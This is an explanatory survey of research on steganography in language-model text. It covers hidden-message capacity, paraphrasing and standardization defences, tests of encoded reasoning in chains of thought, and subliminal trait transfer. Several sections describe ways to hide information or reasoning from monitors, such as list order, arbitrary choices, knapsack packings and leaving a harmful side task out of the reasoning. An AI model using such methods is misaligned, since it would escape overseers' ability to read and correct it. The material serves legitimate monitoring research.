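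Longer outputs can also make up for low entropy without any new method. At Qwen3-8B's rate on competition mathematics, 10,000 tokens of reasoning have room for about fifteen 128-bit keys, while 22 tokens from GPT-2 have room for one. Today's agents can write far more than 10,000 tokens in one task, so the total capacity for hidden messages can grow even if the capacity per token shrinks.

A message that long is harder to read, because each token is another chance for the receiver's probabilities to differ from the sender's. According to Yan and colleagues, they can differ even when both sides use the same model and prompt, if the model runs on a company's servers.

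## How much hidden information survives paraphrasing

The most efficient encoders fail if anyone rewords the text, so a sender who expects paraphrasing needs a cruder code that survives it. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt built several such codes and measured how much of each message remained after paraphrasing.

### Encode, paraphrase, decode, score

In each trial, a program answered a question and hid a random message in the answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a second program that knew the code tried to recover the message from the rewrite. GPT-4 then compared both the original and rewritten answers with a reference answer. Without this comparison, a paraphraser could get a perfect score by deleting everything. The quality of the original answer also matters, because training would eliminate a code that made a model's answers noticeably worse.

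The questions were 256 varied instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset and 254 multiple-choice math problems from the AQUA-RAT dataset. Most of the codes ran on GPT-4, and the paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model as the paraphraser because a stronger one might decode the hidden message and preserve it.

| Code | Where the message goes | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
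| Introductions | which of 16 sentences opens the answer | 4 |
| Age | the age, from 0 to 63, that the chatbot gives for itself | 6 |
| Acronyms | six characters that pass as a name or an acronym | 30 |
| Scratchpad | wherever the model decides, after planning in private | 30 |
| Two adapted watermarks | small shifts in token choice throughout the answer | varied |

The watermark codes needed access to token probabilities, so they ran on Llama 2 7B. Some of the codes allowed for rewording. For example, the program that decoded the introductions compared the first sentence of the paraphrase with all 16 originals and picked the one closest in meaning.

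To estimate capacity, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the whole message arrived intact. If the message has n bits and arrives intact in a fraction f of answers, their estimate is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

The formula assumes that the message is completely scrambled in all other answers. It gives the full n bits when every message arrives, and zero when the receiver does no better than guessing. Its estimate is too low if damaged messages are still partly right, but two other methods of estimating capacity gave similar results.

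After paraphrasing, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the acronym and scratchpad codes got more than 1 bit through, and they damaged the answers most.

These figures are averages, and some messages can arrive complete even when the average is low. The formula gives a capacity of 2 bits for a 30-bit message that arrives intact in 8% of answers. If that message were part of a password, about one answer in twelve would reveal it. Even 2 bits can be enough for encoded reasoning. In Roger and Greenblatt's toy case, the model recorded an election year, but flattering the user required only 1 bit, indicating whether the user was liberal or conservative.

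### Why 615 bits did not become 3

Roger and Greenblatt also measured the entropy of Llama 2's answers. On AlpacaEval, the average answer had 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 bytes, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. On the mathematics problems, it had 521 bits in 807 bytes, or about 646 bits per kilobyte.

The codes in the table with a fixed message length hid at most 30 bits in an answer, far below the entropy of 615 bits. Most of them also ran on GPT-4, whose entropy Roger and Greenblatt did not report. Comparing 615 with 3 therefore doesn't show that paraphrasing removes 99.5% of the hidden information. The result shows how much information these codes could get past this paraphraser, not an upper limit for every possible code.

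After perfect paraphrasing, the amount of hidden information that can survive is limited to the entropy of the answer's meaning. Nobody measured how much of the 783 bits per answer came from meaning, but if only 5% did, up to 39 bits per answer could survive.

Roger and Greenblatt hoped that their codes would be at least as good as any a model could learn, which would make their result a cautious estimate of how much a model could hide. Their programs had some advantages over a model, such as a code agreed in advance and the ability to run long calculations. But a model with long training might find irregularities in language that no human programmer would think of. Roger and Greenblatt also left out codes designed to exploit weaknesses in this particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser after the model was finished.

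### What a paraphraser has to keep

Some of their examples show how a message can survive. One story took place in "a small town called NNOLMH". The paraphraser copied the name, which was the hidden message, because a town's name is part of the story. Another user asked for a password of at least ten characters, and the answer contained "6JUSHQ". The paraphraser kept it even though it was too short, since changing a password would normally make it useless.

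For the acronym code to work, the receiver has to spot the message and the paraphraser has to miss it. If each spots it independently in a fraction q of answers, an n-bit message has a capacity of about nq(1 − q) bits per answer, which is 7.5 bits when n is 30 and q is one half. Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a filter that penalized suspicious answers. They then improved the code to check its own answers and replace suspicious ones with ordinary ones. This version got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser without a penalty from the filter.

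The order of a list can also survive paraphrasing. In another example, the paraphraser reworded an answer's descriptions of ten benefits of exercise but kept them in the same order. Ten items can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a sender could hide 21.8 bits in the order if nobody checked which orders the model normally used. None of the codes in the table was designed to use list order. A sender could similarly hide information in the choice of examples, because a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an unusual example of an abstract idea with another that works as well.

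Technical text is even harder to paraphrase. A cryptographic program may need a large prime number, and a 1,024-bit prime could hide about 1,000 bits of information. The paraphraser might flag the number as suspicious but be unable to generate a replacement. In ordinary code, the order of two function calls might be a free choice, or the second call might depend on the first, and a paraphraser that cannot analyze the program cannot determine whether swapping them is safe. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing such choices in advance, for example by requiring standard examples, primes from a common library and a coding style with few optional choices. This would reduce the meaning entropy itself by narrowing what the model can write.

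### Gentle and aggressive rewriting

Real paraphrasers leave some of the wording intact and damage some of the meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* measured both effects. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to summarize loan applications and secretly mark each applicant as English or Welsh. The model then had to decide from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. Nationality always determined which decision counted as correct, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time.

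An untrained copy of the model paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each of six ways of marking nationality. Its instructions were either to keep every detail (the gentle prompt) or to disrupt any hidden signal while preserving the meaning (the aggressive prompt). The table shows how often the trained model still made the correct decision.

| Signal | Original | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
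| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed list | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo with invented risks | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gentle paraphraser removed only the signal in the grammar. The aggressive one did much better against signals in formatting and wording, but hardly affected the two signals in the meaning. The 38% accuracy is worse than guessing, which could happen if the paraphraser often swapped "employment" and "job". A receiver that knew this could reverse its readings and be right 62% of the time.

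The aggressive paraphraser also made mistakes. A model compared 100 pairs of texts for each signal and found damaged content in 12% to 24% of the aggressive paraphrases and about 3% of the gentle ones overall. One paraphrase turned "12 years" into "a decade and a half". Another turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, making them twelve times as high. Others dropped exact figures or replaced "full-time" with "permanent".

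These errors affected decisions even when there was no hidden signal. On 2,000 ordinary summaries, a model that had never seen the signals rejected 67% of the applications it should have rejected. After aggressive paraphrasing, it rejected only 59% of them, because vaguer wording often hid high expenses or poor cash flow. Performance can therefore drop after paraphrasing even if the model did not rely on a code. An unchanged score does not rule out a code, because the code may have survived.

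The researchers planted simple signals in this experiment, and they note that a code a model developed for itself might be noisier and easier to destroy. However, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in Plain Text* that training under pressure can produce hidden messages that paraphrasing does not fully stop. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information in higher-level choices survives paraphrasing better than information in particular words, though a paraphraser told what to look for removes much of it.

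Researchers can also train the paraphraser to make hidden content readable. In a second experiment, a model tracked coin flips using code words, such as "Sun" or "East" for heads. The researchers rewarded a paraphraser when a model that did not know the code could use the rewritten reasoning nearly as well as the model that did. The paraphraser learned to make most of the hidden information available to both models. This is more useful than destroying the information because a monitor could then read the reasoning, but the training requires a task on which the two models' results can be compared.

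### Seeing the question and fixing the form

Roger and Greenblatt compared two prompts for their paraphraser. In the plain prompt, they told it to keep all the information in the answer but change the format and phrasing. In the other, they also gave it the user's question and told it to keep only what was relevant. Under the plain prompt, the paraphraser should preserve a remark about the chatbot's age. If the second prompt includes a question about exercise, the remark is irrelevant, so the paraphraser may drop it and the 6 bits it carries.

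A paraphraser that sees the question could also ignore the original and write its own answer. To check for this, Roger and Greenblatt compared the paraphrases of GPT-4's mathematics answers with several shortcuts. In one, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote new reasoning from scratch, with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored better than these shortcuts and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the paraphraser was evidently using GPT-4's reasoning.

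Standardization replaces every member of a group of alternatives with the same one. In the patch review, a program could change all four openings to "Overall" and both synonyms to "short", which would remove the 3 bits whatever code the prisoners used. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for agents' outgoing messages that standardizes synonyms, contractions, and active and passive voice. A language model then rephrases the whole message to catch choices the rules do not cover. If that model is unavailable, the filter sends the message without rephrasing it.

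Fixed rules remove every choice they cover, whereas a free paraphrase can accidentally preserve one. For example, a model might reword "Broadly" as "In broad terms" and "Overall" as "All in all", and a receiver could still tell which word the original used. But rules only work for alternatives that somebody has thought of, and words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another.

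Messages between agents are easier to standardize if they have fixed fields. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, gives the example of a planning assistant that reports a tool, a priority and a decision. Three fields can appear in six orders, so their order can carry about 2.6 bits, and fixing the order removes this capacity. But if the sender can freely choose among M acceptable plans, the choice can still carry log₂ M bits, or 2 bits for four plans.

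Tailor proposes a rule that uses a public random number to choose among acceptable plans, leaving the sender no choice. The sender must also prove cryptographically that it followed the rules, which took a median of 27.5 seconds per message in the strictest version. Such a rule also requires someone to specify which plans are equally good, which is much harder for an essay or a software design than for a form with three fields.

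### What paraphrasing costs

On AlpacaEval, paraphrasing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 answers that contained no hidden message reduced their scores by 8%. The score was the share of answers that the GPT-4 judge preferred to a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, the drop was very small compared with the difference between the two models.

The mathematics result is weak evidence about correctness, because the judge compared the apparent quality of the reasoning and ignored whether the final answer was right. In one example, the original answer gave the product of 1/52 and 1/4 as 1/20. The paraphraser, which was supposed to change only the wording, corrected the product to 1/208, but this was still the wrong answer to the question.

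Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to cause larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry or when a user wants help making a text clearer. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's answers added only 5% to the cost. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so users would have waited about 50% longer.

Preventing encoded reasoning would require paraphrasing the chain of thought while the model is still working. Roger and Greenblatt suggested doing this at several points, so that only a few hidden bits could pass from one part of the reasoning to the next. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested how such rewriting affects nine open reasoning models, using problems that all nine had solved, though it was not looking for hidden messages. Another model rewrote the reasoning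 up to a chosen point, and the original model then continued from there eight separate times.

The models usually still reached the right answer, but paraphrasing made their reasoning shorter and less accurate. The paraphraser had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models notice and correct mistakes. In one case it replaced a hesitant opening with "To solve this problem", as if the hesitation were only a matter of style. But writing "wait" can affect a reasoning model's later decisions.

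### Rewriting only suspicious texts

A company could reduce these costs by paraphrasing only the outputs that a detector flags. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) compared this with paraphrasing everything. They took 104 ordinary responses from two open models and made versions with hidden messages. One version hid one to four bits in the choice of synonyms, and another hid about one bit in every token. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model, for the paraphrasing.

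| Rewriting policy | Synonym messages stopped | Token messages stopped | Clean responses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Strict detector | 1 of 104 | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting worked when Dimgba and Williams applied it to every response, but the strict detector missed nearly all the synonym messages. Making the detector more sensitive stopped most of them, but also led to a third of the clean responses being rewritten. In this table, "stopped" means that the receiver could not recover the complete message, so some bits could still have got through. There was little sign of this with the token messages, where about half of the bits the receiver recovered were right, as expected from guessing. Paraphrasing had a similar effect on the secrets of the trained encoder presented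 in 2026.

Dimgba and Williams also used the sensitive detector and 48 of the responses to test senders who learned whether each message had arrived. Senders who always used the same method got 10 bits through in each round. Those who switched between synonyms and token choices after a failure got 19 bits through in each round after the first, all in synonyms. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Varying the paraphrases at random gave the defender no clear advantage.

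## Whether language models hide information themselves

In most of the paraphrasing experiments, researchers supplied the code. A model that wasn't given a code would hide information only if it were able to and something in its training had led it to. Researchers test this ability by telling or training models to hide something. To find out whether models hide information in practice, they look for signs of a code in reasoning that models wrote without being asked to use one.

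### Writing and reading a hidden message

Zolkowski and colleagues found in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) that leading models could hide messages on request. As is usual in such tests, they counted a message as passed only if the reader recovered it, so a low score could mean that the writer failed to hide the message or that the reader failed to find it.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored the writer and the reader separately. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash ordinary requests, such as requests for travel advice, along with a short secret phrase and a rule for encoding it. Each model then tried to recover the phrase from its own texts. A program given the phrase also searched each text for it with a fixed set of decoding methods.

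The readers recovered the phrase from 4,821 of 7,200 texts (67%). The program found the phrase in another 168 texts where the reader had missed it. In 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini, the program found the phrase in a form the instructions had not asked for. For example, a model told to use binary might write a word with an odd number of letters for each 1 and an even number for each 0. The researchers discovered some of the unexpected forms by looking through the texts, so they checked for coincidences by searching 1,500 texts for unrelated phrases, and found none.

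The readers differed even more than the writers. From 158 texts that used word lengths in this way, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. When the researchers gave the two weaker readers the correct string of ones and zeros for a sample of 12 such texts, GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 12 and Claude 11, so their main difficulty was extracting the string from the text.

Finally, the researchers edited texts that Gemini had read correctly and asked it to read them again.

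| Edit | Texts | Old phrase returned | New phrase returned | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording that kept the phrase | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole phrase replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

When the hidden phrase changed from "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini still returned "media molds us". It probably filled in the phrase that made sense. It did detect the change when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", which also makes sense.

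Earlier success rates therefore describe a particular writer and reader together. They understate the writer's success if the reader missed messages that were there, and overstate it if the reader repaired messages that the writer had garbled. In this study, the readers recovered a hidden phrase from 67% of the texts, but the program could confirm one in only about 56%. Some of the difference may be forms that the program did not cover. With its original methods, the program ranked Gemini last of the three writers, at 42.8%. After the researchers added methods for the unexpected forms, Gemini ranked first on the same texts, at 71.0%.

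### Reasoning in disguise

Reasoning in code is a further step, because the model also has to compute as it writes.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on a simple step towards this. Each model answered an opinion question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while secretly counting. The first letters of its sentences had to encode a sequence of numbers, with a different letter for each digit. Many models scored close to zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, did well only on short sequences.

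| Digits to hide | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Ordinary text would match about 6% of the digits by chance, so the results on short sequences show a real ability. But the prompt gave the start, end and step of each sequence, so the model had very little to work out. Karpov treats counting this way as a minimum requirement for reasoning in the same way.

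Refusals also affected the scores. The GPT-5 models scored lower than the older GPT-4.1, and they refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused to hide anything but then partly complied.

Karpov also gave five models arithmetic and school mathematics problems to solve in the same kind of code. In 83 trials, no model both solved the problem and hid working that led to the answer. GPT-5.2 got two answers right, but its code was meaningless, so it had probably solved those problems internally. These trials are weak evidence about models in general, because a model that succeeded 3% of the time could still fail 83 times in a row, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not among the five.

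Schulz and colleagues compared three abilities more thoroughly: hiding numbers from the prompt, reasoning in an undisguised code, and reasoning in a code disguised as an answer to another question. In one disguised task, the model solved a mathematics problem for the user while keeping a running total of other numbers in the formatting of its words. The researchers turned off the models' chains of thought, so the models could write only in their answers.

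Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models a description of the task and two examples. Several models could hide supplied numbers accurately without making a monitor suspicious. When the models had to calculate the numbers themselves, they hid the first few correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and only copied them into the text. On the harder of two tasks, which resembled tracking a ball under one of five cups as someone shuffles them, no model did better with disguised notes than with no notes.

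Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small improvement from disguised notes in a task where the model tracked a yes-or-no value through a few changes. After trying to reproduce this result, Schulz and colleagues concluded that the improvement probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

Training on finished examples helped, but disguised reasoning took much longer to learn. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to reach 95% accuracy at keeping a running total of nine numbers, recorded only as the remainder after division by 3.

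| Model | Hiding supplied numbers | Reasoning in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

All six learned to reason in the undisguised code within 200 steps. Reinforcement learning worked less well for disguised reasoning. The Qwen model learned to hide supplied numbers in about 100 steps, but with disguised reasoning its accuracy was still 69% after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

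An ordinary answer has more than enough entropy to hold a running total, and the same models could hide numbers they were given in it. The limit was the models' skill, so the capacity of a text can greatly overstate how much reasoning a model can hide there.

### Free choices make it easier

Disguised reasoning was much easier in a task full of free choices. In a knapsack problem, the model chooses which weighted items to pack. Schulz and colleagues had models try several packings and keep the best one. The packings they tried along the way hardly mattered, so a model could record a number by including or leaving out the first few items each time.

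GPT-5.5 used this method to track a yes-or-no value through 24 changes. It gave the correct final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it could not write anything down. The other eight models in this test failed. But the small Qwen model, which had stalled at 69% on the ordinary task, reached 100% on a nine-step knapsack version after about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

In a harder version, the researchers rewarded only a correct final answer. The small Qwen model learned nothing, but a version with about ten times as many parameters reached 100% within 30 steps. It had started using the hidden notes because they helped it get the answer, although the prompt still described the code. To check that successful models used their notes, the researchers changed one hidden value partway through. Most models carried the error forward and the others lost track, which suggests they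 were reading the notes back.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hiding information is usually difficult because the model has to read its last hidden value, update it and encode the result while also writing a sensible answer. In the knapsack task, almost any item is a sensible answer, so the model only has to do the first three. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, monitors should pay particular attention to arbitrary choices in agents' work, such as variable names in a program.

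The results may understate what the largest models could learn. Schulz and colleagues could prompt the leading commercial models but not train them, so they did most of the training on smaller ones. They also left Claude models out of every prompting test except the knapsack one, because these models often refused.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

These tests do not show whether a model hides reasoning on its own. Training on hard problems might teach it to do so, without anyone intending it, by rewarding habits of wording that help it solve them. For example, a model might use a numbered list when a particular method looked promising and a bulleted list otherwise, then rely on that difference later.

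In 2025, Fabien Roger tested whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model made by Anthropic, hid information in the wording of its reasoning. He took 10,000 chains of thought in which the model had solved mathematics problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained one copy of the Claude 3.7 base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If a code in the original wording had helped the model solve problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer.

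The two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Roger also trained other copies either to skip the reasoning or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both kinds did poorly, so the model needed the content of the reasoning, not just the extra tokens.

Roger did not paraphrase the reasoning while the model was working, because an unfamiliar style can distract a model even if its reasoning contains no hidden code. In an exploratory test, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its MATH accuracy by 7%. Training a model on the paraphrases first lets it get used to the new style.

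A paraphraser may leave part of a code intact. Roger roughly allowed for this by assuming that the paraphrases had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. Hidden reasoning would then have added at most five times the measured loss of around 1.4 percentage points, or about 7 points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points, so on this estimate most of its benefit came from the visible content.

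The estimate assumes that a code loses its usefulness in proportion to how much of it the paraphraser destroys. But a code that repeated each signal several times could lose a fifth of its signals and work as well as before. The measurement is also imprecise, because with 1,500 attempts per copy, chance alone could shift the difference by a point or more, and multiplying by five enlarges that error too. Roger wrote that a loss of 5 points in a future model would worry him very much. By the same calculation, hidden reasoning could then account for up to 25 points.

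### Objections and replies

Readers of the experiment pointed out that a paraphraser can translate a code without removing it. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into plain paragraphs, the new model could learn the translated code. Roger replied that his paraphraser followed rules that made the style more uniform and chose its wording at random, both of which should disrupt such a consistent translation. From reading the paraphrases, he judged that a good part of the original style was gone, but he agreed that he could not tell exactly how much.

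Another reader worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with its successor and preserve it while paraphrasing. Roger thought this very unlikely, but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. He had given up on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku because he had trouble getting it to paraphrase long texts.

The same reader asked why a model would learn to hide reasoning in mathematics unless training had penalized it for writing too much. Roger answered that the chains of thought came from runs with a fairly generous limit on length. He thought the result mostly rules out the idea that English is so inefficient that even mild pressure to be brief would make models develop a lot of hidden reasoning. He thought it would be interesting to repeat the test with tighter limits.

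Codes in the meaning of a text would survive the paraphrasing. Roger guessed that models used these codes as little as codes in wording, but his experiment did not test that guess. It also could not reveal a model that reasoned openly about mathematics and only rarely hid something, because rare hiding would barely change an average score.

### The test on a newer model

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview and in April 2026 published the result in the model's system card, a report on tests of a new model. The experiment used 9,000 chains of thought from training on mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased them. The copies trained on original and paraphrased reasoning again performed very similarly. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, both solved about 86% of the problems, while a copy trained without reasoning solved 16%.

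Anthropic took the chains of thought from an earlier version of the model to save effort. That version had already gone through most of the reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects that hidden reasoning would develop gradually.

The card also warns that the model may not write down everything that would be useful to a monitor. In another test, Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task without being noticed. When the monitor could read its reasoning, the model succeeded in roughly 4–5% of runs, largely because it tended not to mention the side task there, which is a way to hide plans without using a secret code.

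Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the chain of thought accidentally affected the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. A model can learn from such episodes to make its reasoning look acceptable. This does not invalidate the paraphrasing result for mathematics, but it makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent intentions.

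### Strange words in released models

Some released models have written reasoning that people can't follow. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, cite a measurement in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. They also cite tests in which the later GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often made sense in the sentence, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

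Such text is undisguised, but it could still contain reasoning in the kind of code that Schulz and colleagues found to be easy to learn. The participants offer less worrying explanations. A model's language may drift during training because nothing rewards it for writing like a person, and later models may pick up the habit by training on an earlier model's reasoning. One researcher who helped measure the odd words said that safety training seemed to cause most of the repetition, although words had already begun to change meaning before that training.

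Another participant described a chain of thought that repeated the same 14-word phrase 14 times. A loop like this can hide little information, because each word is almost certain once the pattern is established. The researcher who had measured the words agreed that the repetition did nothing useful, but maintained that other illegible passages helped the model.

Faulty software can also make a model look as if it is writing in code. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 often wrote gibberish while answering difficult science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29% scored above 7.

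The answers improved as well. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's answers. The gibberish therefore probably came from a fault in how the first company ran the model. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. But he noted that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would have helped it more.

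Developers' later reports are mixed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' poor control of their reasoning as reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning at will should find it harder to mislead a monitor. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes that model's reasoning as denser than before and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, ranks that model among the best the company has tested at controlling their chains of thought and completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The contents pages of both cards list tests of this control but not the paraphrasing experiment.

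## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

Text can also carry information that nobody tried to hide in it. Companies often train one language model on text written by another, and the new model can pick up preferences that the text never mentions. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on those replies, without the instruction about owls. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like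 That*.

A control student learned from lists that the same model had written without the instruction, so any consistent difference between the two students had to come from the instruction. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, testing preferences for politicians. Their control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78%.

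The original experiments used GPT-4o, models from the GPT-4.1 family and Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences also passed through code and chains of thought about mathematics. Teacher models trained to behave badly passed this on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. But a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

When a model continues a list of random numbers, almost all of its choices are free. Ten numbers between 0 and 999 can carry about 100 bits, and identifying one of 16 animals takes only 4. Van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the teacher to single digits, which cut the capacity from about 10 bits per number to 3.3. The effect grew stronger for every animal but one, although they had expected it to weaken. Capacity was therefore not limiting the effect.

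### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and giving the teacher a trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. This also slightly changes its outputs on inputs that have nothing to do with the trait. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, so the outputs shift by about JΔ_T. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights by Δ_S, where

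Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

and η sets the size of the step. The product on the left is positive if the two changes point partly in the same direction. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the trait left those particular outputs unchanged. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because it differs from the teacher in many ways besides the trait.

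The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the full training of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

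On average, the training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition. On a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are unrelated, the alignment averaged 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component towards digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

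In most of the language model experiments, the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, so its weights do not change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's lists gave the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the effect. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector to the original model did not change its stated preference, and students did not acquire the preference.

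### Divergence tokens

In September 2025, Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a small share of the tokens, which they called divergence tokens. Suppose an owl teacher and a cat teacher continue the same list, each always choosing its most likely token. They write the same digits at most positions, but at a few the owl teacher might write 7 where the cat teacher would write 2. Resampling would class those choices as free, and they affect only a model that later trains on the list.

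The researchers then masked the divergence tokens, so the student still saw them but did not learn to predict them. This removed most of the transfer. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again on three open models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data. Of the signals they compared for choosing individual tokens to mask, divergence tokens worked best overall. Dropping whole lists that contained many divergence tokens worked less well, perhaps because the important tokens are scattered over many lists.

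Divergence tokens may not fully explain the transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number. They then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those rates, which removed any link between neighbouring numbers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In earlier work on instruction-tuned models, similar changes had largely eliminated the effect. The share of the information carried by number frequencies alone seems to depend on the model.

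### Rewording the data

Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer weakened when they paraphrased the student's prompts so that the prompts no longer matched the teacher's. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried this with chains of thought about mathematics, and the preference still transferred in many cases. Both experiments left the wording of the teacher's answers unchanged.

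Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases as training data. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a word filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a student trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases named it 19 points more often than a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles, under 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

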